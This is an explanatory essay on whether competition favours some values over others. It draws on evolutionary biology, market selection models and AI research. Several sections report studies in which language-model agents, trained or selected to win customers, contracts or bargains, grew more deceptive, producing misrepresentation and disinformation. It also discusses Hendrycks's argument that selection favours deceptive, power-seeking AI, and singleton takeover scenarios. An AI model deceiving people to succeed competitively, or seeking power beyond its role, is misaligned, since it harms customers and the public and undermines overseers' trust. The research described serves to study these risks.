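# Will competition keep favouring some values over others, or can agents separate their values from their success?

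## What does it mean for values and success to be coupled?

An agent's values are what it ultimately tries to bring about, as distinct from the means it uses. The agent can be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program that pursues goals. Values and success are coupled when an agent's values affect how much power and how many resources it and its successors gain. They are decoupled when agents with different values do equally well. The difference matters most over long periods. Under coupling, agents whose values help them grow hold an increasing share of resources, so competition eventually determines what those resources are used for. Under decoupling, that depends instead on who held what at the start, what agents persuade one another to want, and what they conclude on reflection.

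The question draws on evolutionary biology and economics, and people who study advanced artificial intelligence and the very long run have recently taken it up. In a public talk in July 2025, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed how good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against others. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human values themselves evolved through Malthusian competition, the struggle that begins when a population grows to the limit of its food supply.

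A related term is "value erosion". *Value erosion*, an entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, borrows a phrase from Allan Dafoe to define it as a process in which competition could spread forms of life that lock in bad values. Coupling is more neutral because it doesn't imply that the winning values are bad.

### Two firms

Suppose two firms each earn 5% a year on their capital. Firm A reinvests all of it. Firm B's owners care about curing malaria and give a fifth of each year's profit to that cause. A therefore grows at 5% a year and B at 4%. B's owners may be better people and equally good managers, but their firm will be a shrinking part of the economy for as long as they keep doing this.

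Success here means the share of power and resources that an agent and its successors hold. A successor is any later version, copy, descendant or designed replacement of the agent. A firm's successors, for example, include its next board of directors and any subsidiary that outlives it. Competition means any process in which agents' shares change relative to one another, whether or not the agents fight, bid for the same customers or know of each other's existence.

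The example leaves open what A's owners value. They may love money for its own sake, or they may care about malaria as much as B's owners do and intend to give everything away in fifty years. Their behaviour in the market does not reveal which, and much of the dispute over coupling depends on this.

Coupling also usually holds between some values but not others. If the owners of a third company, Firm C, give a fifth of their profit to an opera house, B and C both lose ground to A but grow at the same rate, so competition doesn't shift the balance between medicine and opera. A difference in growth counts as coupling only if the values cause it. If C happens to own a good patent, opera gains for a while at the expense of malaria medicine, but this is luck, and medicine would have gained if B had owned the patent instead.

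### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's account of this kind of change to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal growth), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population changes. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he also offers reformulations. *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out that the summary is best read as a conditional. It describes what happens if a population meets the three principles, and whether future agents will meet them is in dispute.

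Lewontin's principles cover firms too, because they specify no mechanism of inheritance. He noted that cultural transmission would work as well as genes, so a company charter that binds each new board to give away a fifth of profits counts as inheritance. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, A's share of the whole can grow while B's shrinks, even if A takes no customers from B.

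Under the inheritance condition, successors must inherit the tendency to grow fast or slowly. If B's heirs stop the giving as soon as they take over, B grows slowly only under its founders, and the long-run mix of firms hardly changes.

We also have to specify whose success we mean. Lewontin describes a mould, *Aspergillus*, in which a mutant factor in the cell fluid multiplies faster than the normal version and tends to crowd it out. Moulds that carry only the mutant die. Selection within the organism therefore favours the mutant, while selection between organisms favours the normal form, and each limits the other. Similarly, valuing a large budget may help a department head rise within a company but cause the company to lose to its rivals.

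### The arithmetic of shares

Let A and B start with equal capital. After *t* years A's share of the total is

1.05^*t* / (1.05^*t* + 1.04^*t*).

After 100 years A has multiplied its capital about 131 times and B about 50 times, so A holds 72% of the total. After 200 years it holds 87%, and after 500 years 99%. The ratio of A's capital to B's grows by a little under 1% a year and doubles about every 72 years, whatever the starting point. If A had begun with 1% of the total, it would have matched B after roughly 480 years.

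B still becomes about fifty times richer over a century, even though its share falls. If the total could grow forever, B's owners might not mind the falling share. Share matters when the total is limited, for instance once someone has claimed all the land, or all the matter and energy within reach.

The larger the advantage, the faster the less successful type declines. Lewontin reports that one type of evening primrose pollen has a 2.7 to 1 advantage over another in each generation, which is enough to cut the frequency of the inferior gene tenfold in 2.3 generations if nothing opposes it. At the firms' gap of one percentage point, B's capital takes about 240 years to fall tenfold relative to A's.

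If both firms instead grow at the same rate, the two terms in the formula are equal at every date, and A's share stays at one half. Unequal starting shares would also stay fixed. In this simplest case of decoupling, agents still differ in what they want, and they may all be growing very fast, but competition no longer changes their shares.

Coupling can depend on the environment. Lewontin recounts experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let strands of RNA replicate in a test tube containing chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. When they added a substance that interferes with copying, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes at those rates. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had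 no advantage.

Something like this could keep Firm B from falling behind. If customers pay more for a generous company's goods, and this raises B's return from 5% to 6.25%, B can give away a fifth of its profit and still grow at 5%. So whether a value puts an agent at a disadvantage depends on both the agent and its environment, and it makes little sense to call a value "uncompetitive" without specifying the environment.

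Decoupling is a weaker condition than lock-in, in which the values that govern the future have stopped changing. Agents whose values make no difference to their growth can still argue, reflect and change their minds. Coupling can also lead to lock-in, if one group wins everything and then keeps its values fixed.

### Possible minds and prevailing minds

Two claims by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, come up constantly in this debate, and each can seem to settle more than it does. Both appear in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012).

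The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and such skill can serve any purpose. A very capable machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach, or calculating the digits of pi.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are logically possible. He adds that it does not make a mind with a given goal easy to build, and it does not imply that such a mind would last among rivals. An agent could be extremely capable and want above all to give away everything it owns on its first day, but it would then own nothing. Bostrom similarly notes that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns the range of variation, the first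 of Lewontin's conditions, and does not address growth or inheritance.

Some reject the orthogonality thesis itself. *The Value Alignment Problem* argues that a fully autonomous AI would have to maintain itself and have purposes of its own, and that the thesis is false of such systems. If so, values and success would be coupled even before agents began to compete, because an autonomous agent could have only certain purposes. But self-maintenance alone does not seem enough to show that an agent's values are restricted. An agent can maintain itself for the sake of something else, as B's owners maintain their machinery for the sake of malaria patients.

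According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain means are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with modest goals can have uses for a lot of resources. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use material from distant stars to defend it, or to compute better ways of running it. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them.

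If the pi-calculator and the malaria charity both want capital, technology and security first, they may behave alike, grow alike and keep their shares for a long time. The case for decoupling rests on this convergence. But the thesis is only that such means raise the chances of success for many goals in many situations. Agents may still gain unequally from them or give up different amounts to use them, and a difference of one percentage point was enough to ruin Firm B's share. Bostrom is also cautious about competition, the setting that matters most here. His clearest cases involve an agent without serious rivals. Where agents of similar power compete, he writes, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways not yet fully understood, and a late starter may find that others have already taken everything worth having.

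### The argument over decoupling

In the central debate, one side argues that competition will keep changing the mix of values because agents with certain values will gain resources faster than others, as people who prize hard work may outdo people who prize pleasure. The other side replies that an agent with enough foresight and self-control can see when indulging its values now would weaken it later. It can then adopt whatever strategy a more competitive agent would have chosen, and later use the gains to pursue its own values. But this works only if the agent's future self and its successors still share its values. Ensuring that takes more resources for some agents than for others, since an agent content to see any successor in power has little need to check.

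The middle step is the deferral argument. In the example, B's owners would stop giving, match A's growth for a century, and then spend a far larger fortune on malaria. The argument relies on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the "strategy-stealing assumption", the broader claim that a group can copy any strategy for gaining long-run influence that a group of similar size with other values might use. The last step concerns value stability, or how closely an agent's successors share its values.

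The answer to this debate affects what we should expect if machines reach human-level ability and begin to improve themselves. There are three broad possibilities.

In one scenario, a single AI system pulls far ahead of everything else. As it improves itself, it comes to pursue one fixed goal consistently, and it then shapes the future around that goal. It becomes what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent challenges to itself. Selection among rivals stops because no variation remains. Values could still have affected which system got there first, so competition may already have favoured some values before it ended.

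Another possibility is perfect delegation, in which improvement spreads across a whole economy of AI systems and each system designs successors that share its values exactly. Machines can copy and inspect themselves in ways that animals cannot, so the initial values persist through every later generation in their original proportions.

Faithful copying alone cannot keep the proportions of different values constant. In Lewontin's terms, it makes inheritance perfect, and selection is most efficient when inheritance is perfect and growth is unequal. If every successor of Firm B faithfully gave away a fifth of its profits, B's line would dwindle exactly as the formula predicts. The proportions stay constant only if the agents also compete equally hard, so the scenario needs the deferral argument too.

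The remaining possibility is that competition continues. Change again spreads across an economy of machines, but the machines cannot reliably build successors with exactly their own values. The future then resembles ordinary history, but moves faster. Values keep changing, partly because of where they began, partly through random drift, and partly because some values do better than others.

How likely competition is to continue remains a matter of judgement. In 2022, one writer who thought the scenario was neglected gave it a probability of more than 30%, but did not claim to be confident that it would happen. The writer reached this figure by weighing the arguments, without a model or data. Still, a probability that high would matter a good deal to anyone who plans to let a trusted agent compete now and use its gains later, because the plan works only if the agent's values survive the competition.

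## Why would competition favour some values over others?

Firm B fell behind because its owners spent part of their profit on something other than growth. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked what would happen if every agent faced that choice and hardly anyone had money to spare.

### What a small cost does

Bostrom imagines an economy with two kinds of agent. Eudaemonic agents, named after the Greek word for flourishing, spend some of their time and income on things they value for their own sake, such as humour, love, art, dancing and conversation. Fitness-maximizers do these things only as far as it helps them survive and multiply. If music takes time or income and doesn't help an agent survive or multiply, the fitness-maximizers grow faster. If they keep growing faster, they end up with nearly the whole economy, however few they were at the start.

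Firm B grew richer even as its share fell. Whether an agent that spends money on music also grows richer depends on its surplus, meaning what it has left after paying for its own upkeep. If it earns 100 a month, needs 50 for upkeep and spends 2 on music, it has 48 left to invest. A rival that doesn't spend on music has 50, so the music lover slowly falls behind but still gets richer. If upkeep is 99 and the agent still spends 2 on music, it is short by 1 every month and goes under when its savings run out, while the rival just survives.

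Many human societies have recently had a surplus because their economies grew faster than their populations. Bostrom uses uploads, which are computer emulations of particular human brains, to show how that surplus could disappear. An upload can copy itself as fast as it can find hardware. If copies compete for work, wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy, and an agent that lives on its wages has nothing left to spend on music. Agents that own land or capital would still have a surplus, but they would be back in Firm B's position.

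Even if evolution gave us these pleasures because they were useful, they need not remain useful. Bostrom takes seriously the idea that wit and dancing may have worked as displays that are hard to fake, since only a healthy and clever person has the energy to spare for them. But an agent that can open its records or code to inspection has an easier way to prove its quality.

The same paper describes a stranger possibility, in which minds buy more and more of their abilities as standard modules because the modules are better or cheaper than what they replace. If consciousness depends on the old, integrated way of organising a mind, it could disappear through a series of sensible purchases. This could happen without anyone disliking consciousness, because minds that kept the old arrangement would pay more to do the same work.

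The argument requires very little variation, because a single fitness-maximizer is enough, and a careless edit might produce one even if nobody builds one on purpose. It requires a good deal of inheritance, because the copies of a fitness-maximizer must stay fitness-maximizers and not turn to other pursuits once they are comfortable, which is easier to believe of software than of human families. It also assumes that Bostrom's music lovers spend resources on music while they are competing, though a patient one might wait. Finally, it assumes that no competitor can change the rules of the competition, which is why Bostrom's remedy is a singleton.

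### Later versions of the argument

In Bostrom's story, a particular kind of agent wins. "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes how competition can have similar results even when all the agents are alike and none cares only about growth. In any contest over some quantity, a participant may gain an edge by sacrificing something else it values. The others then have to do the same or drop out, and in the end everyone is in the same position as before, but without the thing they gave up. Alexander calls whatever drives this process Moloch, after a god to whom parents sacrificed children.

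In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter stops one farm's waste and costs $300 a month. If every farm filters, each makes $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he makes $999 and the others make $699 each. When *k* farms have stopped filtering, a farm that still filters earns 700 − *k* and a farm that doesn't earns 1,000 − *k*. A farmer who is still filtering therefore gains $299 a month by stopping, however many others have stopped, but if they all stop, they all earn nothing.

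Alexander's argument doesn't require biological inheritance, because farmers can copy one another. This makes it apply very widely, but it also weakens the conclusion about values. All thousand farmers may still value clean water while they pollute it, and they would take a way out if someone offered one. For their values to change as well as their conduct, something further has to happen. Perhaps the conscientious farmers go bankrupt and less conscientious people buy their farms, or perhaps people gradually stop caring about what they had to give up. Alexander also lists things that hold the process back, including spare resources, physical limits and coordination, and he worries that technology will weaken some of them.

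In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, starts from a narrower problem. A developer in a race may cut corners on safety because safety slows it down. Dafoe argues that the same pressure applies to any value that trades off against performance, and his present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. He calls the long-run result value erosion, and it ends in lock-in. Unlike the damage to the lake, which can be reversed if the farmers change their behaviour, this loss is permanent because no one remains who would want to restore what was lost. The argument assumes that variation among competitors eventually ends, since the mix of values can go on changing while they still differ.

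Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied Lewontin's conditions to machines in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Developers build many different systems and copy what worked in earlier ones, and businesses and armies keep the systems that serve them best. Hendrycks concludes that selection will tend to produce AI systems that are selfish in the biologist's sense, with traits that help them spread even when this harms others. He expects those traits to include deception and the pursuit of power. On this account, selection already happens when a manager cancels one AI subscription and buys more of another, and it doesn't require uploads or machines that reproduce by themselves.

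Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that while people decide which systems to copy, the process resembles domestication and may favour obedience. Managers choose systems for reasons, as dog breeders choose dogs, and breeders have produced many docile dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that systems which reproduced without human supervision could be dangerous. I think their argument depends on what the people choosing can observe about the systems.

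 A buyer who can't tell an honest system from one that merely seems honest will end up selecting for the appearance.

### Waste and disadvantage

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes negative-sum competition from the real disadvantage of holding some values, and he thinks Alexander's essay blurs the two. Negative-sum competition leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. The fish farmers are in this position, and they need to find a contract that all of them can trust. When some values are at a real disadvantage, one side does better than it would under any agreement that protected the other, so Firm A has no reason to sign a treaty that lets Firm B catch up. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about negative-sum competition because everyone involved wants it to stop. He is less hopeful about disadvantage, and his hardest case is a rival that wants only to grow.

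The standard examples fall on both sides of this line, depending on the details.

Two states in an arms race might each spend 10% of national income on weapons, although the balance between them would be the same at 2%. If both want the money for other things, a treaty with inspections makes both better off. If the leaders of one state love having a large army, they won't sign. Even a treaty that works leaves some disadvantages in place, since a state that refuses on principle to bomb cities is still weaker than one that would, whatever the cap on warheads.

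Overwork divides into two similar cases. In the first, two junior lawyers who want the same promotion may each work 70 hours a week, even though the same one would have won it if both had worked 50. If both would rather work less, a cap on hours would help them both. In the second, one lawyer prefers the work to free evenings, while the other wants to see his children. Without a cap, she gets the promotion, and over time the senior ranks fill with people like her. The firm could still impose a cap, but it would no longer benefit both lawyers, because she would be worse off.

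Pollution looks like waste in Alexander's lake because the farms foul their own water. If the pollution harmed only a village downstream, each farmer who switched off his filter would save $300 a month at no cost to the other farmers. The farmers would have no reason among themselves to agree to filter, and one who kept filtering because he cared about the village would be $300 a month poorer than neighbours who stopped. If the damage came to more than $300,000 a month, the villagers could in principle pay all thousand farms to filter and still be better off, which would make it a problem of agreement again. So whether competition favours some values over others depends on who can bargain and what they can offer.

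Negative-sum competition can also select among values while it lasts. A farmer who keeps filtering out of principle earns nothing once 700 farms have stopped. If the farmers sign the contract a year after he has sold up, the lake and the remaining farmers' incomes recover, but he has already lost his farm.

### Training language models to win customers

Experiments now support some of these claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source material.

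For each item, a model wrote two rival messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty characters who read both, gave their thoughts and chose one. In one training method, the first model learned to imitate the message most characters preferred and the reasoning behind it. In a second, it also learned to predict the characters' thoughts. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

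The competitive gains were modest. The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of the simulated choices against the original models, where 50% would be an even contest. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou treat these as 925 independent judgements, although they came from only 38 people, so the result is less certain than their significance test implies.

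A third model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content. The ranges below cover the two versions of the training.

| Share of messages flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4–2.6% |
| Populist language (elections) | 26.7% | 29.9–30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5–25.0% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
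| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% | 4.0–4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5–6.6% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.6% | 1.7–1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2–1.4% |

Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten comparisons, but the sizes of the changes are easy to misread. The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama's training. In the version that gained 6.3 points in sales, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

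Deception and success also did not always go together. One version of Qwen's sales training raised misrepresentation from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen, but improved its win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The checks were also crude. The disinformation check flagged any figure missing from the source, even if the figure was true.

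When El and Zou repeated the work with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of short biographies, populist language rose again, by 19% on average, and so did misrepresentation, by 18% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The audiences in both versions were simulated, and El and Zou acknowledge that real readers may know enough to penalise made-up claims.

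### Selected values or rewarded behaviour?

In this experiment, each model's message competed with another draft by the same model, and training changed what the model wrote. No agent gained resources or went out of business, so the experiment is closer to Alexander's fish farmers than to Bostrom's music lovers. All five checks used messages written for the task, so they can't show whether a model has come to care less about the truth or has learned what sort of advertisement wins.

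The distinction is less sharp for a model than for a farmer, because training changes the model itself. El and Zou cite Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on unsafe material about one narrow subject also behaved badly on other subjects. Rewarding one behaviour can therefore change other things about the model. It is not yet known whether training a model to make sales has this effect.

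The newer experiments vary the set-up. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions as they went. The agents developed ways of misrepresenting their abilities and won more contracts. Agents that were merely given permission to deceive did so more, but didn't win more often. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also reports strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns about training them to maximise financial returns.

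Deception spreads by selection only if it helps agents succeed, and the evidence for that is weaker. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents running rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents had instructions to make a profit, which neither encouraged nor forbade deception. About 12.6% of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Roughly two thirds of these were false claims, many of which may have been mistakes.

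Models that earned more when running a business alone were no more likely to send false emails, and these emails became less common as the year went on. The decline also appeared within individual businesses, so bankruptcy among the worst offenders can't fully explain it. Neither result directly measures whether a false email raised the sender's profit. But if competition simply made agents steadily more dishonest, we would expect false emails to become more common.

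Other simulated markets suggest that some deception leaves everyone worse off, as in the fish-farm example. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares markets where sellers have only their reputations at stake with markets that add warrants, a form of guarantee. When sellers faced higher fees or a debt crisis, warrants reduced deception almost to zero and raised both sellers' profits and buyers' benefits. If both sides gain from the guarantee, honesty was not a lasting disadvantage under those conditions. In a price war, however, warrants lost much of their effect, and deception rose to about the same level as in markets without them.

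*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to selection in Lewontin's sense. Twenty agents solve arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. They all use the same language model and differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each problem. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for any answer. When one goes bankrupt, a new agent replaces it, using an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents have no memory and never learn how the market pays them.

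In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, errors are free, but each token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent writes costs one unit. The agents' output fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". The second market didn't penalise correct answers, but working through a sum uses tokens, and the agents that did so went bankrupt first.

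Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random, to test the effect of copying alone. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although the change was not statistically significant. Copying errors therefore can't explain the collapse.

The two markets also illustrate Bostrom's point about surplus. By the end, the average agent in the token market was spending 160 units to earn 100, so small differences in wordiness determined which agents survived. In eight of ten runs, all the survivors descended from a single founder. In the accuracy market, the average agent was making about 70 units a round by the end, and descendants of about five founders remained. The markets also differ in other ways, so surplus may not fully explain why more founders' lines survived in the accuracy market.

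Selection need not favour conduct this bleak. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) in which agents could give resources to one another and the more successful half survived into each new generation. Generosity increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment did not control for the effects of copying, but its results suggest that the outcome depends on the agents as well as the rules.

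The system prompts in the token market are hard to call values, because they mostly describe a way of working and the underlying model never changed. Still, an instruction to check one's sums resembles the taste for music in Bostrom's example, since it uses resources and earns nothing in the market. An agent that loved music and understood the market might put off playing until it had resources to spare. The agents in this experiment could not do the same, because they never knew which of their behaviours put them at a disadvantage.

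## What do models of markets and evolution say is selected?

Economists have modelled markets in which traders, unlike the agents in the token market, know the prices and can plan over an unlimited future. Competition in these models still penalises some traits, but it does not penalise a taste for music.

### The market selection hypothesis

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a market can reward good decisions even when nobody knows how to make them. Some firms make a profit, perhaps by luck, and survive. Others imitate them, and after a while the remaining firms look as though they had worked out the best policy. In 1953 Milton Friedman similarly defended the assumption that firms maximise profit by arguing that a firm that does anything else will tend to lose resources. In finance, the idea became the market selection hypothesis, which says that traders with accurate beliefs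 win money from traders with inaccurate ones until the accurate traders own nearly everything and their beliefs determine prices.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley modelled the hypothesis formally in 1992, with mixed results. Sandroni (2000) summarises their finding in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*: if all traders save at the same rate, the one who maximises the expected logarithm of next period's outcome ends up with all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the richest trader in the long run need not be the best forecaster, because a trader can forecast well and still bet badly. For example, someone who knows that 60% of years are wet, and stakes everything on a wet year every time, loses it all in the first dry one.

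Sandroni let the traders choose how much to save. Among those with the same discount factor (β), accurate forecasters prosper and inaccurate ones are driven out of the market. A trader with a β of 0.97 cares 97% as much about next year as about this one.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, let discount factors differ as well. They found that in complete markets, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. Markets are complete when traders can buy a contract on every event that might affect them. In this model, a trader fails to survive if his consumption falls towards zero.

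### The ratio of two traders' shares

The result is easiest to derive for traders with logarithmic utility, for whom a 1% rise in spending is worth the same whether they are rich or poor. Such a trader divides her wealth among its uses in proportion to the weight she gives each. Spending this year has a weight of 1, next year β, the year after β², and so on, and these weights sum to 1/(1 − β). She therefore spends a fraction 1 − β of her wealth this year and saves the fraction β.

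She puts what she keeps into contracts on next year's events. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether the year will be wet or dry, and she gives a wet year the probability *p*. If her wealth is *W*, she spends *p*β*W* on contracts that pay only in a wet year. If each contract pays 1 and costs *q*, she will have *p*β*W*/*q* after a wet year. A second trader pays the same price *q*, so it cancels when we divide one trader's wealth by the other's. After *t* years,

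share₁(*t*) / share₂(*t*) = (share₁(0) / share₂(0)) × (β₁/β₂)^*t* × (*P*₁/*P*₂),

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the two traders gave at the start to the whole sequence of events that then happened.

If the traders have the same beliefs, the last term is 1 and only patience matters. If two traders start with equal shares and their β values are 0.97 and 0.96, the more patient one will hold about 74% of the total after 100 years and about 89% after 200. Firm B's giving had the same effect as a slightly lower β, because each year B carried forward about 99% as much as Firm A.

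Now suppose the traders are equally patient but have different beliefs. Half of all years are wet. One trader knows this, and the other thinks 60% are. Each wet year multiplies the mistaken trader's wealth relative to his rival's by 0.6/0.5, and each dry year multiplies it by 0.4/0.5. One year of each leaves him with 96% of his former relative wealth. After 50 wet and 50 dry years, the accurate trader is 7.7 times as rich as he is. An error of about seven percentage points, instead of ten, would have cost him as much as the gap in patience between 0.97 and 0.96.

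Traders who revise their beliefs lose much less. A trader might start by treating every possible proportion of wet years as equally likely, then update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. After the same century, he would be behind the accurate trader by a factor of 8. After 10,000 years, half of them wet, he would be behind by a factor of only 80, while the trader who never gave up his 60% would be behind by a factor with 89 digits. Blume and Easley show more generally that, other things equal, the market favours Bayesians who did not rule out the truth at the start. Selection among these Bayesians depends on how large a range of possibilities they began with.

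So traders can largely make up for a lack of knowledge by learning, and they can use the same methods whatever they want to buy, unless their values require them to keep believing something false about the economy. Impatience is harder to remedy, because a trader with a low β has made no mistake, and raising her β would change what she wants.

The formula contains no term for what the traders buy. One may spend her yearly budget on opera and another on mosquito nets, and the price of opera tickets may double, but their shares of wealth stay the same. This holds as long as taste affects how a trader divides the budget but not how large it is. It also depends on the generous assumptions that traders live forever and always honour their contracts, and that nobody can spend money on an army and take what the others own.

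The result doesn't require logarithmic utility. In any complete market, the value of an extra unit of consumption to one trader, weighted by her patience and beliefs, stays in a fixed ratio to the same quantity for any other trader. If the first trader's weight grows without limit relative to the second's, the unweighted value of an extra unit to the second must grow without limit relative to its value to the first. When the total amount of goods is bounded, this requires the second trader's consumption to shrink towards zero. The traders' attitudes to risk affect only how fast this happens.

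### Where the result fails

Blume and Easley also show that these conclusions can fail in incomplete markets, where other features of a trader's preferences may affect survival. If nobody sells insurance against famine, two traders with the same β and the same beliefs may save different amounts. The one who dreads a bad year more saves more and can end up richer. Overestimating the risk of famine may even help a trader. In a complete market he would waste money on famine contracts, but without them he can only save, and his savings earn a return.

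Missing markets can protect the impatient too. In a complete market, an impatient trader sells his future income to pay for consumption now, and eventually nearly everything he earns belongs to his creditors. But most legal systems limit how much of their future wages people can pledge, so an impatient worker may own nothing and still have a wage to spend every year, though more patient people come to own the capital.

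In a growing economy, an investor's survival depends on relative risk aversion as well as patience and accuracy, even when markets are complete. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), by Hongjun Yan, gives each investor a survival index based on these three traits, and only the investor with the lowest index survives. Relative risk aversion measures how fast extra money loses its value to a person as they grow richer. Doubling someone's spending halves the value of an extra pound to them if their relative risk aversion is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if it is 3.

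Without uncertainty, the index is the investor's yearly discount rate plus her risk aversion times the economy's growth rate. Suppose the economy grows at 2% a year. One investor has a discount rate of 4% and a risk aversion of 1, so her index is 6%. Another has a discount rate of only 1% but a risk aversion of 3, so her index is 7%. The second investor is more patient, but she loses because she expects to be richer later and puts little value on having even more by then, so she spends sooner. Once the first investor owns nearly everything, the second's consumption grows at about 1.7% a year, more slowly than the economy.

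This matters for values because risk aversion here reflects how easily an agent's wants are satisfied. Someone who wants a comfortable house and a garden will soon have little use for more money, while someone who wants as many mosquito nets as possible will always have a use for it. So in a growing economy, competition can favour wants that are hard to satisfy, even among equally patient agents.

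Selection may also take a very long time. In Yan's calibrations, the market removes investors with false beliefs "excessively" slowly when all investors have the same preferences. The share formula helps explain why. Suppose yearly returns vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and one investor overestimates the average return by one point. For traders with logarithmic utility, the ratio of shares moves against him by about an eighth of 1% a year on average and takes some 550 years to double. If two investors instead differ only in β, with values of 0.97 and 0.96, the ratio doubles in 67 years. The mistaken investor would still win if his yearly discount rate were 0.2 percentage points lower than his rival's. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* also finds that slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate.

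Luck can make one trader much richer than another who is equally fit. Suppose half of all years are wet, but one trader believes 60% are and another believes 40% are. Neither has an advantage. But if a century has ten more wet years than dry ones, which would be unremarkable, the first trader will end up nearly 58 times as rich as the second. In a later paper on asset prices, Blume and Easley also show that the survival conditions from the earlier theorems are necessary but not sufficient. Conversely, *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes conditions under which different beliefs can persist because some traders partly follow the market's consensus.

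### How natural selection could produce impatience

If patience pays so well, it is odd that people have so little of it. The anthropologist Alan Rogers offered an evolutionary explanation. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, assumed that human preferences had reached an equilibrium in which no mutation that changed them could spread. He then considered a mother who can either use some resources now or invest them for her daughter, who will receive the return one generation later, at the age her mother is now. At the same age, both have the same prospects of further children. But the daughter shares only half of her mother's genes, so in a population of constant size the investment is worthwhile only if it at least doubles. If a generation lasts *T* years, this implies an interest rate of

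(ln 2)/*T* + the rate of population growth.

If a generation lasts 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906, and the population isn't growing, the discount rate is 2.4% a year. Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with long-run interest rates. His model also predicts that young adults discount the future fastest. It predicts that a woman of 20 will value a benefit that arrives when she is 40 at about half its full worth.

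The prediction about interest rates has not held up. In a comment with the same title, Robson and Szentes (2008) pointed out that one market rate can't suit mothers of different ages. A mother of 20 who saves for a newborn needs about 3.5% a year to double her money by the time her daughter is 20, but a mother of 30 who saves until her daughter is 30 needs only 2.3%. In Robson and Szentes's worked example, mothers make no such transfers. They also found that Rogers had given all children the same value, although a child who receives more from her parents is more likely to survive.

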